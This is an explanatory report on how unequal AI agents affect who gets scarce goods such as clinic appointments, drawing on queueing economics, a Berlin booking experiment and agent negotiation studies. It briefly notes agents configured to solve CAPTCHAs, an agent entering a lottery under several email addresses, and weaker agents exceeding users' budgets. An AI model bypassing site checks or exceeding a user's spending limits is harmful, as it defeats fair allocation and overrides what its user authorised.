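# Unequal AI agents and access to scarce goods

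## Scarce goods, the rules that allocate them, and what an AI agent changes

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks for a user, such as watching a clinic's booking page and completing a reservation. Suppose the clinic releases ten appointments at 8 a.m. and forty patients want one. Thirty will go without, and anything that improves one patient's chance worsens somebody else's. The appointments are scarce goods because more people want them at their set price than can have them. Concert tickets, tables at small restaurants, rented homes and jobs are often scarce in the same way. If some patients have agents that complete the form within seconds, while others have slower agents or book by hand, the software may influence who sees a doctor.

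Since before AI agents existed, resellers have used bots to buy up tickets and appointments. These bots are scripts that repeat a fixed online action, and someone has to write each one for a particular site and repair it when the site changes. An AI agent takes an instruction in ordinary language and navigates the site itself, so a patient who has never written code can do something similar.

### Why the price leaves a queue

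The clinic could raise its charge until only ten patients still wanted an appointment. But a public health service keeps charges low or at zero because it wants treatment to depend on illness rather than income. Governments cap some rents and fix the fee for a driving test for similar reasons. Some private sellers also charge less than they could. A restaurant that auctioned its Saturday tables would annoy the regulars who fill it on Tuesdays, and a band may want its tickets to go to devoted fans rather than the highest bidders. For jobs, the price is the wage, and an employer with two hundred applicants seldom cuts it until only one is left, because the person willing to accept the lowest wage may also be the worst at the job or the first to leave.

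In all these cases, some people would pay more than the set price. Because they cannot, they have a reason to compete with time, attention or software instead, and resellers have a reason to step in. In a small example from August 2026, the San Francisco start-up behind Instinct, a personal AI agent, gave each user five invitations for newcomers. Some soon appeared for sale on eBay, although the service is free, according to Globes' *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק*.

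### Five allocation rules

Where the price leaves more takers than goods, an allocation rule, meaning the procedure that decides who gets a scarce good, has to do the rest. Price can also be the rule itself. Five rules are common:

- **First come, first served.** The clinic gives its appointments to the first ten valid requests.
- **Lottery.** Everyone who enters by a deadline has the same chance, as when a marathon draws its runners by ballot. Forty patients drawing for ten appointments would have a 25% chance each.
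- **Price.** The good goes to whoever pays most, at an auction or, less openly, when a hotel raises its rates for a festival weekend.
- **Need.** The most urgent case goes first: a nurse in an emergency department sends chest pain through ahead of a sprained ankle.
- **Selection among applicants.** A landlord compares would-be tenants, or a manager compares candidates for a post, and picks one.

Real procedures often mix these rules. A clinic may hold back two of its ten appointments for urgent cases and release the other eight at 8 a.m. A landlord who in principle chooses among applicants may in practice take the first acceptable one, so speed matters even though it isn't part of the stated rule.

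### What an agent can add

An agent can help its user in four ways, and each counts for more under some rules than under others.

Speed matters most when goods are allocated first come, first served. An AI agent can have a patient's details ready and submit the form faster than a person can type. But an agent that reads each page before it clicks may well be slower than a reseller's single-purpose bot.

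Persistence matters when goods appear at unpredictable times. If a patient cancels at 2.40 p.m., the free appointment goes to whoever happens to check next, and an agent can check all day. Checking a page repeatedly for an opening is called polling. OpenAI's agents, called dots, can watch pages for price drops and schedule changes, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*.

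Volume of attempts helps even in a lottery. Say that one patient's agent submits five entries under different email addresses while the other 39 patients submit one each, and the clinic draws ten of the 44 entries. Her chance of at least one appointment rises from 25% to about 74%, and everyone else's falls to about 23%. A clinic that verifies identity can stop this. It cannot stop her from entering five separate draws at five clinics, which at 25% each gives her a 76% chance of at least one success without breaking any rule. (If every patient did the same, each draw would have more entrants and the gain would disappear.)

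The quality of an application or message matters when a person or program reads it. A better cover letter may help someone get a job, and a clearer account of symptoms may help on a form used to rank patients by need. Under the price rule, an agent can time a bid or negotiate, but it cannot supply the money.

Agents also differ in how far their developers' rules constrain them. Anthropic's Claude Duet describes what it plans to do and waits for the user's approval before it sends a message, pays, signs a document or deletes a file. It blocks some actions, such as trading securities, even when the user approves them, according to NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?*. Meta's Muse also checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Waiting for approval protects the user from unwanted purchases, but she could miss a concert ticket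 that sells out in seconds if she doesn't respond in time.

Developers can also give agents more freedom. Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang said the company trained its newer model, Muse Wonder, to try other approaches when a task such as a restaurant booking hits a setback, where an earlier agent might have asked the user for guidance right away, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder AI Model With Paid Plans* (2026). Users can also configure Muse and Instinct to solve CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to try to tell people from bots, according to Business Today's *Meta Muse AI could cost up to ₹8,999 in India*. An agent whose developer forbade this would stop at the test, even if it were otherwise fast and capable.

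### The access gap and the capability gap

It is easy to confuse the access gap with the capability gap. The access gap is the difference in outcomes between people who use an agent and people who do not, and the capability gap is the difference in outcomes between users of stronger and weaker agents.

The clinic shows how they come apart. Assume, unrealistically, that an agent always beats a person at the keyboard and that all agents are equally fast. The forty patients' chances then depend on how many of them have one:

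| Patients with an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance without | Access gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 23% | 77 points |
| 10 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 40 | 25% | nobody is without | none |

If one patient uses an agent, that patient does very well, and the chances of the other 39 fall only from 25% to 23%. If ten patients use agents, the other thirty have no chance. If all forty do, everyone's chance is 25% again, but anyone who then gave up their agent would have none.

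Now suppose ten of the forty pay for an agent that is always half a second faster than the free one the other thirty use. The ten get every appointment, even though all forty have an agent. Giving everyone a free basic agent would therefore close the access gap but not the capability gap, which in this example is as wide as it can be. Real agents fail often enough that actual gaps should be smaller, but how much smaller is an empirical question.

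### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader framework. It defines agentic inequality as the gaps in power and results that can open up when people differ along three dimensions: whether they have AI agents, how good those agents are, and how many they have.

Availability is whether a person can use an agent at all. A capable product must exist in her country, be legal there and have the infrastructure to run on. She must also be able to afford it, understand it and use it in her own language. Sharp and colleagues add that some people without agents have chosen not to use them.

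Quality here means how good a single agent is. It has five parts: core intelligence, operating speed, reliability, the use of outside tools and data, and disposition (behavioural tendencies such as aggressiveness in a negotiation). These parts need not become widely available together. For example, cheaper computing may spread intelligence widely while a few platforms still control which agents can connect to their systems.

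Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. Several modest agents can sometimes outperform one advanced agent, though each additional agent helps less when the agents are much alike. A second copy would add little on a single booking page that the first already checks every few seconds, but ten copies would be more useful for applying to ten landlords.

The access gap corresponds roughly to availability, and the capability gap to quality and quantity together. The number of attempts falls mostly under quantity, while speed and good writing fall mostly under quality. A developer's constraints correspond most closely to disposition, but only loosely, because a rule the developer imposes on an agent is not quite the same as the agent's own tendencies.

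Sharp and colleagues think unequal access to AI agents differs from earlier digital divides in two ways. First, a person with many agents is more like someone directing a workforce than someone with a better tool. Second, the agents may compete with one another directly, in place of the people they act for.

They think AI agents could either increase or reduce inequality. Affluent people could use premium agents to get better outcomes from health or legal systems, and if public services start to design their procedures around agents, citizens without one would fall behind. But cheap agents could also fill in forms and pursue entitlements for people who can't manage the paperwork now, a burden that falls disproportionately on lower-income groups. A "good-enough" tier might serve most everyday purposes. They expect broad access to basic systems, with continuing inequality in the most valuable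 uses. This is more an argument about mechanisms than a finding, and they acknowledge that many of the technologies involved remain largely unmeasured.

Scarce goods are a harder case for the optimistic half of that argument. An entitlement is open to everyone who qualifies, so an agent that claims it for one family takes nothing from the neighbours. The clinic has only ten appointments, however, so each one an agent books is unavailable to someone else. An agent that is good enough to claim an entitlement may also be too slow for a race, where arriving half a second late gets the same result as having no agent. But the present arrangement already favours people who have a fast connection and are free at 8 a.m. A bus driver who is working then would gain from even a mediocre free agent. Whether agents make the allocation worse depends partly on how good it was before.

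### The agents on sale in late 2026

Sharp and colleagues' paper, dated 28 August 2026, still described capable agents as difficult to use. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that had gone viral in January, required some technical knowledge. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse, which doesn't require that knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you*. Users give it tasks in a chat much like a text thread, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse has its own computer and browser in Meta's cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the app.

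OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, at first only for business customers and for individuals on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. By early December, OpenAI was extending dots to its $20 Plus plan and to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. The company gave no date for free accounts, though one of its executives had told a columnist, in a review carried by The Indian Express, that it expected dots to become free eventually.

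Two of the agents are themselves scarce goods. Instinct, which people message on WhatsApp or by text, was still letting users in only by invitation or from a waiting list in late November because the company was adding computing capacity, according to OKDiario's *Instinct, el asistente con IA al que le escribes por WhatsApp*. Anthropic opened a trial of Claude Duet on 21 October for professionals and small business owners in the United States, also through a waiting list. People Matters' *Anthropic brings Claude Duet AI agent app to India* covers the extension to India in November. Anthropic renamed its more expensive plans on 30 October, according to Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*. Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* gives the entry price.

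| Agent | Lowest monthly price | Dearer plans | Who can get it | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Free | $20 and $100 | Free plan in the US, Canada, Japan and Singapore | Axios; Business Today |
| dots (OpenAI) | $20 | From $100, with a $500 option | Paying subscribers in eligible markets | Engadget; Engadget |
| Instinct | Free | None published | Invitation or waiting list | OKDiario |
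| Claude Duet (Anthropic) | $20 | $100 and $200 | Waiting list for subscribers in the US and India | Engadget; People Matters; Soha |

Paying more brings different benefits with different agents. With Muse, it gives users a stronger model. dpa-AFX reported that Muse Wonder was already available on the $20 and $100 plans, whereas Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* described a plan to bring it to Muse, starting with paying subscribers. On either account, free users have to wait. With dots, OpenAI told Engadget that the agent chooses its models in the same way on the $20 and $100 plans but that the plans have different daily usage caps, which it did not disclose. A user can also run several dots, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained*, and Plus subscribers get only their first at no extra cost, so additional dots may come to cost extra.

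Claude Duet is the clearest example of how frequent checking costs money. It draws on the same allowance as the rest of a user's Claude subscription. Anthropic designed it to check connected accounts only every few hours, "because checking nonstop would use up your plan's limits much faster". According to Soha, the $200 plan has ten times the weekly allowance of the $20 plan. An agent that checks every few hours will miss most cancelled appointments at a busy clinic.

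But a more expensive agent is not always better at a given errand. Anthropic concedes that Duet is weaker at personal tasks such as buying tickets, so a patient on the $200 plan might do better at 8 a.m. with the free version of Muse. The Indian Express columnist, who tried Muse and dots for two weeks in October, judged Muse, which was free, better overall than dots, which then cost $100, although dots got him a table at a 12-seat restaurant.

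## Models and laboratory tests of which booking rules reward speed

Suppose the clinic now has ten appointments for a hundred patients. Ten of the patients have AI agents, which again always beat a person at the keyboard.

Under first come, first served, the ten patients who use AI agents take all ten slots and the other ninety get none. If the clinic instead holds a lottery with one entry per patient, each has a 10% chance of getting a slot and speed gives no advantage.

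If the clinic doesn't verify identity, each agent can submit five entries. The clinic then has 140 entries, 50 of them from agent users, so one of them wins the first draw 36% of the time. If the clinic discards a winner's other entries and keeps drawing until it has filled all ten slots, each agent user has roughly a 33% chance of getting a slot and everyone else has about a 7.5% chance.

Now give all hundred patients the same agent:

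| Rule | Patients with an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance without |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Lottery, one entry each | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Lottery, five entries per agent user | 10 | about 33% | about 7.5% |
| First come, first served | 100 | 10% | nobody is without |
| Lottery, five entries each | 100 | 10% | nobody is without |

The odds return to 10%, but the patients now have to pay for the agents. Say an appointment is worth $100 to each of them. Under first come, first served, the first patient to get an agent raises her chance from 10% to 100%, a gain worth $90. Once everyone has one she is back at 10%, but she would have no chance without it, so she would pay up to $10 to keep it. If all hundred patients pay $10, they spend $1,000 between them, which is the full value of the ten appointments. (Real patients use agents for other things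 too, so only part of a subscription counts as a cost of the race.)

### Paying with time

Long before they had agents, people used up the value of scarce goods in this way by waiting in line. *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting* (Barzel 1974) developed the economics of such waiting. According to the essay *Rationing By Racing*, Barzel starts from the idea that when a money price can't allocate a good, some other method does. Under first come, first served, people arrive early, so they give up time as well as any money they pay. Unlike a $30 fee, which goes to the clinic, the hour a patient spends in line goes to no one.

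Hirsch and Tang (2025), in *Cued to Queue*, model a line for scarce goods as an auction in which people bid with time. In their running example, a food pantry will hand out 50 parcels at noon and more than 50 people want one. Someone who comes earlier is more likely to get a parcel but loses more of the day. If nobody hears how long the line is, people arrive in order of how much they value a parcel. If they suddenly learn that the line is longer than they thought, many may rush to join at once. If more people rush to join than there are parcels left, chance decides who gets them.

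Agents could turn every release of appointments into a rush. All of them can be ready at 8 a.m. with almost no effort from their users, and if they are equally fast, the slots go to whichever requests the server happens to process first.

Hirsch and Tang show that a rush can raise or lower total welfare, which they measure as the value people get from the good minus the time they spend waiting. A rush sorts people less well, but it can also save them time. Two simplified cases with ten slots and a hundred patients show how either effect can be larger.

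In the first case, patients value an appointment at between 0 and 100 minutes of waiting, spread evenly over that range. The ten patients who value it most get the slots, but each has to wait about 89 minutes to keep the eleventh out. Their appointments are worth about 95 minutes on average, so they gain about 5.5 minutes each, or 55 in total. If a lottery assigned the slots and nobody had to wait, the ten winners would gain an average of 50 minutes each, or 500 in total.

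In the second case, an appointment is worth 1,000 minutes to ten patients and 10 minutes to the other ninety. The ten need to wait only slightly longer than 10 minutes, and together they gain about 9,900. A random draw would give them one slot between them on average, and the total gain would fall to 1,090. Free waiting does the most harm, then, when a few people want the good far more than everyone else. (Hirsch and Tang state the condition in terms of the hazard rate of the distribution of values. A rush raises welfare when that rate is increasing, as in the first case's even spread, and lowers it when the rate is decreasing, as in distributions with a long tail of very high values.)

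Their model assumes that a minute of waiting is the same loss for everyone. In practice, an hour in line costs a well-paid person more in lost wages, although she may also want the good more. Lecture notes from Clemson University (2005) on Barzel's problem set the price of the good equal to the wage multiplied by the time in line, and assume that wages are proportional to income. Demand is q = αPᵝIᵞ, where P is this price, I is income, β is the price elasticity (how many per cent demand changes when the price rises by 1%) and γ is the corresponding income elasticity. If each person wants one unit, the longest wait she will accept is proportional to her income raised to the power γ/|β| − 1. Richer people will therefore wait longer only if γ is greater than |β|, that is, if demand responds more strongly to income than to price. If γ is smaller than |β|, the queue favours lower-paid people.

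### When an agent does the waiting

Some economists defend tedious procedures because such procedures deter people who would benefit little. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such a procedure an ordeal, meaning a pure burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. They imagine one person who would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a welfare payment and another who would gain 10. If applying reduces a person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first applies.

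If an agent reduced the trouble of applying from 11 units to 1, both people would now apply. The first would save 10 units of trouble, a clear improvement if the programme can pay everyone who qualifies. At the clinic, though, the second person would compete with the first for the same ten slots. If a hundred mildly interested patients join the hundred who were already trying, the original patients' chance of getting a slot falls from 10% to 5%. And if only the second person has a fast agent, she may well book first, and the ordeal would then favour people who own agents.

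The old queue may not have sorted people well either. Nichols and Zeckhauser say that an ordeal sorts better when it is lighter for those who stand to benefit more. Their example is Medicaid, the American public health programme, paying for treatment only in hospital. Most seriously ill people would prefer to be in hospital anyway, so the requirement is a small burden for them. Refreshing a booking page, by contrast, may be harder for a very sick patient than for a healthy one. *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, a study of a cash-transfer programme in 400 Indonesian villages, makes the related point that time spent applying costs a rich person more money but may still be a greater hardship for a poor one.

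A bus driver who is working at 8 a.m. can't join the online queue however badly she needs a doctor, while an office worker with a mild rash can easily refresh the page at her desk. If both have equally good agents, their chances become equal. But the clinic loses the information the queue did provide, because a patient who would have waited two hours and one who would have given up after five minutes now send identical requests. To put the patient who would have waited longer ahead, the clinic would have to ask about symptoms directly.

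### The speed race in financial markets

Stock exchanges have had a similar problem for years. Most process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. When news changes what a share is worth, some offers at the old price stay open for an instant, and the fastest trader can take them before their owners withdraw them. Trading firms have therefore spent enormous sums on fast data connections. When one firm invests, its rivals come under pressure to invest too, much as patients come under pressure to get an agent when other patients have one.

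In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy. The exchange collects orders over a very short interval and clears them together at a single price. A trader whose order arrives slightly ahead of a rival's usually gains nothing, because both orders fall into the same batch and the one with the better price is filled first.

Hakimov, Heller and colleagues (2019), in *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems*, compare this proposal with their own plan for collecting appointment requests in batches. The comparison holds for the race to be first, because in both settings a fixed collection period removes the reward for being slightly faster, and so the reason to keep spending on speed.

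The comparison with batch trading fails in other respects. Traders in a batch still compete on price, but a free appointment has no price, so a lottery has to choose among the requests. The period for collecting requests must also be much longer. A fraction of a second is enough when every competitor is a computer, but it would shut out patients who type their requests. Hagenbach and Kübler (2021), in *Allocation of online appointments*, suggest that a week might suit foreigners who need residence-permit appointments at French prefectures. Traders also have to pay for the shares they get from extra orders, whereas people can make extra requests for a free appointment at no cost unless the booking system limits them.

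Hakimov and colleagues and Hagenbach and Kübler both warn that releasing slots at unpredictable times can help bots, which watch the page continuously while people can't. A clinic that tried this as a simpler way to end the 8 a.m. race could give the same advantage to an AI agent that polls the page every few seconds.

### How resellers profit from immediate booking

Hakimov and colleagues took up the subject after hearing from the German Foreign Office, whose consulates had trouble with people reselling visa appointments. The final version of their paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2021, models one reseller and multiple applicants, each of whom privately knows how much an appointment is worth to her.

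The reseller first decides whether to pay a fixed cost to enter the market. If it enters, it announces a price, and each applicant then either buys its service or applies directly. The reseller sees how many customers it has before deciding how many requests to submit, and it refunds any customer it fails to get a slot for.

The model assumes that under immediate booking, the paper's name for online first come, first served, the reseller's software always beats the applicants. The reseller's best strategy is to book every slot under invented names, even slots for which it has no customer. The extra bookings cost it nothing and leave direct applicants no chance of getting a slot. Every applicant who values an appointment at more than the reseller's price therefore buys from the reseller.

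Reselling appointments can work even when there are enough for everyone, because the reseller creates the shortage by booking slots under invented names. Checking names at the appointment doesn't stop this. Once the reseller has a customer, it cancels the original booking, and when the slot reappears online, its software immediately rebooks it under the customer's name.

A refundable deposit does not necessarily keep resellers out. In an example from Hakimov and colleagues' online appendix, 20 applicants compete for 15 slots, an appointment is worth between 10 and 100 to each applicant, and entering the market costs the reseller 100. The office takes a deposit of 2 on every booking, which the reseller loses whenever it cancels a slot to rebook it for a customer. The reseller still enters, charges 28 and expects a profit of 259. An applicant near the margin has a 21% chance of getting a slot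 if she applies directly and a 97% chance if she pays the reseller, so many choose to pay.

### The batch system

Hakimov and colleagues propose replacing immediate booking with a batch system (called "deferred" in the 2019 version of their paper). The office collects requests over a period such as a day and accepts only one per identity. At the end of the period, it gives everyone a slot if there are enough, and otherwise allocates the slots at random. A cancelled slot goes into the next period's batch instead of reappearing on the page immediately.

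The treatment of cancelled slots matters as much as the lottery does. A reseller that wins a slot under an invented name can no longer pass it to a customer, because cancelling the slot would return it to a lottery that anyone might win. The reseller can help a customer only by applying in her name, which she could do herself.

In the ten-slot example, a patient has a 10% chance of getting a slot whether she applies directly or through a reseller, so she has no reason to pay the reseller. If the reseller added 900 requests under invented names, everyone's chance would fall to 1%, including its own customers'. The model therefore has an equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own) where all applicants apply directly and the reseller stays out.

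A reseller with no customers, however, has nothing to lose from flooding the draw, so it could threaten to flood it unless somebody buys. One applicant with a lot at stake might pay to prevent this, and everybody else would benefit without paying. The reseller can therefore expect only about one customer. The online appendix shows that, when there are more applicants than slots, the reseller's expected revenue can't exceed 55% of the highest value any applicant could place on a slot. If entering costs more than that, the reseller stays out. A deposit on slots won under invented names also makes the threat too expensive to carry out, so deposits help more under the batch system than under immediate booking.

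### The laboratory test

Hakimov and colleagues tested the model's predictions in an experiment with 240 participants at the Technical University of Berlin. Each of the 40 groups had one reseller and five applicants. Every round had four slots. All five applicants each wanted a slot in high-demand rounds, but only three did in low-demand rounds.

The computer randomly assigned each applicant a value of between 50 and 100 points for a slot. A reseller paid 150 points to enter a round and could charge between 15 and 85 points. Applicants earned the value of their slot, minus the price if they bought it from the reseller. Each point was worth two cents, and participants took home €14.73 on average.

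Combining the two booking systems with the two levels of demand gave four treatments. Every group played all four in blocks of five rounds, starting with immediate booking, and then repeated the sequence, for 40 rounds. The table gives the results of the second pass, when participants had tried each treatment once. Profits are averaged over all resellers, including those who stayed out, and the researchers adjusted applicants' earnings to make the two levels of demand comparable.

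| Treatment | Resellers entering | Reseller's profit per round | Applicant's earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate booking, high demand | 79% | 22.8 points | 37 points |
| Immediate booking, low demand | 47% | about −20 points | 55 points |
| Batch system, high demand | 20.5% | −22.7 points | 69 points |
| Batch system, low demand | 7.5% | −10 points | 74 points |

Reselling was profitable only under immediate booking with high demand. Even then, the profit was well below the 70 points the model predicted, partly because applicants refused to buy in about a quarter of the cases in which buying would have earned them something. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that some applicants wanted to punish the reseller or didn't expect it to take every slot.

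The resellers needed time to understand the batch system. The first time they faced it with high demand, 29 of the 40 entered, but by the last round only six did. Of the 137 times a reseller entered under these conditions, it sold nothing 68 times and made a profit only twice, earning 15 points each time. Some tried to block the draw with large numbers of fake applicants, but that didn't lead more people to buy in later rounds.

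Resellers seem to have stopped entering because of the booking rule, rather than because they lost interest as the session went on. Both explanations were possible because every group began with immediate booking, but most resellers entered again when immediate booking with high demand returned in round 21.

When demand was high, both systems filled around 90% of the slots by the end. Applicants did better under the batch system mainly because they no longer paid a reseller.

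The batch system also did not favour the people who wanted an appointment most. Hakimov and colleagues ranked the applicants in each high-demand round from 1, for the highest value, to 5. In rounds where exactly two applicants got a slot, their average rank was 2.10 under immediate booking and 3.07 under the batch system. A random choice would give 3. Under immediate booking, the reseller's price had screened out applicants who valued a slot less. In rounds where all four slots went to applicants, the difference was much smaller, with an average rank of 2.88 under immediate booking and 3.01 under the batch system.

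The researchers don't think a public office should allocate appointments by willingness to pay, and in practice a high price may exclude poor people rather than those who care least about getting an appointment. They suggest ways for a lottery to use some information about applicants. Applicants could rank the available times, and the office could give extra lottery tickets to people with urgent needs or long waits.

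### The identity condition, and agents that book for their own users

The batch system works only if the office checks identity at the appointment. Otherwise, a reseller could fill the draw with invented names, win nearly all the slots and sell them to anyone. *Black market for appointments* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, therefore describes the system as suited to public offices and overbooked trains but not to concerts or major sporting events, where checking everyone's ID is too burdensome.

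An AI agent that books for its own user differs from a reseller in almost every respect that the experiment measured. It books under the user's real name, so it doesn't need to cancel and rebook. It has no unsold slots to leave empty and no market-entry cost to recover from customers. Resellers in the experiment left when they lost money, but a patient keeps her agent if it gets her appointments.

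Identity checks alone would therefore not slow such an agent down under first come, first served. Hagenbach and Kübler consider a similar case, in which a reseller can't change the name on a booking. They conclude that it could still make itself indispensable by collecting its customers' identities in advance and taking every slot as soon as it appears. An AI agent already has its user's identity, so it could gain the same advantage if it is fast enough.

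The experiment's software let the reseller book before anyone else, and whatever the reseller left went at random to those who had applied directly. Participants didn't compete on speed, so the experiment doesn't show how much speed is enough to win a booking. All the applicants also had the same means of applying, so the results don't show the effect of the capability gap.

The arithmetic of the draw does carry over to the clinic. If the clinic accepts one request per verified patient, a request has the same chance of being drawn whether the patient typed it or her agent sent it within a millisecond. This follows from the rule and doesn't depend on how anyone behaved in Berlin.

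But it is true only of a single draw. Suppose the clinic holds a draw every day and the odds stay at 10%. A patient whose agent enters her every day for a week has a 52% chance of at least one appointment, while a patient who remembers to enter on only two days has a 19% chance. Giving extra tickets to people who have waited a long time would widen the gap if the clinic measured waiting by draws entered, because the agent would never miss one. The agent could also start entering draws before its user needed an appointment. Hakimov and colleagues describe something similar in Stockholm, where parents put newborn children on the waiting list for rented flats because the wait has reached 20 years.

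## Experiments in which AI agents of unequal strength compete

Since 2025, researchers have measured the capability gap, which the Berlin experiment didn't cover, by having agents built on different AI models compete. In most of these experiments, the agents haggle over a price. The results are good evidence that the gap exists but weaker evidence about who would get a clinic appointment.

### Project Deal

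In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded people's actual belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office and gave each $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and their answers shaped the agents' instructions. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting their users again.

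Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed or in which version goods would actually be exchanged. That version was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, across more than 500 listed items. The comparison of models depends on the two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands.

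Many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, with the same belongings and instructions, so Anthropic could compare each person's results under the two models. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
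| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A difference of a couple of dollars mattered in this market, where the median price was $12. The difference was much larger on a few items. For example, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

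The number of deals is better evidence of who obtains a contested item. Each person listed about eight items, so a 6.6-point higher chance of selling each one adds about half a sale. Most of the two extra deals were therefore probably purchases. Since the goods were mostly one-offs, whatever an Opus agent bought became unavailable to anyone else. This is a rough inference, because the estimate for sales is imprecise and some items may have had only one interested buyer.

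Opus agents also charged Haiku agents an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 for other Opus agents. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the like-for-like estimate of $2.45 in the table, and part of it probably reflects which items the agents traded. Anthropic adds that even the like-for-like estimates could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and the market was deliberately friendly. More importantly for bookings, the software gave agents their turns at random, so a faster agent gained nothing from its speed.

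### Whether people with the weaker model noticed

Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of each deal before revealing which model had represented them. The scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the fair midpoint of 4. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise that they are worse off.

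The survey is weaker evidence for this than the market is for the price gap. If the fairness scale ran from buyer to seller, a Haiku user's bad purchases and bad sales could cancel out in the average. Participants also ranked the four bundles of goods they would have ended up with. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus bundle and 11 their Haiku bundle. With so few people, 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a modest preference could easily have gone undetected.

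Still, few people are likely to have noticed. Someone who receives $38 for a broken bike cannot know that another agent would have got $65. A patient who fails to get an appointment at least knows it, though she may blame bad luck rather than her agent.

### Unequal models bargaining over a price

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of models on simulated purchases. Each of nine models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families acted as both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. The agents bargained for up to 30 rounds over each of 50 real products, drawn from electronics, vehicles and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers repeated each negotiation with five buyer budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

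One experiment measured the financial cost of using a weak agent by comparing DeepSeek-R1, the strong model, with three weaker ones. The baseline was the price a DeepSeek-R1 buyer paid a DeepSeek-R1 seller.

| Weaker model | As buyer, pays | As seller, receives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.09% more | 14.13% less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.09% more | 7.62% less |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.10% more | 6.94% less |

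A weak agent therefore cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. These percentages come from only 39 negotiations, those that ended in a deal under all seven pairings. The average baseline payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive real estate dominates the figures. The percentages also leave out everyone who failed to get a deal, which is the outcome that matters most for a scarce good.

A strong negotiator can close fewer deals. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's o3 kept prices high as a seller and won the largest discounts as a buyer, but as a seller it closed fewer deals than average at every budget level. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than average, but on thin margins. The experiments did not have several buyers competing for one item. If they had, an agent that held out for a better price might have lost the item to one that accepted the price offered.

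Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Buyers' agents with larger budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and the average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the top of the budget range than at the bottom. A rich user who tells her agent how much she can spend may therefore pay more than a poor one.

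The researchers kept their prompts simple and did not tune them for each model, so better instructions might narrow or widen these gaps. They also relied on GPT-4o to estimate wholesale costs and to judge when the agents had reached a deal.

### The same model with different users

Two people with the same model can also get different results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), the economists Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used Toyota Camry with other participants' agents. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked.

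A seller who failed to reach a deal would get $18,000 by trading the car in, and a buyer who failed would pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were dividing a surplus of $4,000. A price of $20,000 would split it evenly, while $21,000 would give the seller $3,000 and the buyer $1,000. Participants earned a bonus in proportion to their agents' gains, so they all had the goal of maximizing those gains.

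The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated the same sale in person. Imas and colleagues found that participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, and a numerical representation of the instructions' wording explained 63%. Participants' gender and personality predicted outcomes even though the agents had no information about either. *Agentic Interactions* calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency". Differences in this skill could put some users at a disadvantage even if everybody had the same model.

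A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that took part in 182,812 negotiations. Their paper, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), identifies prompting strategy as a central influence on the results.

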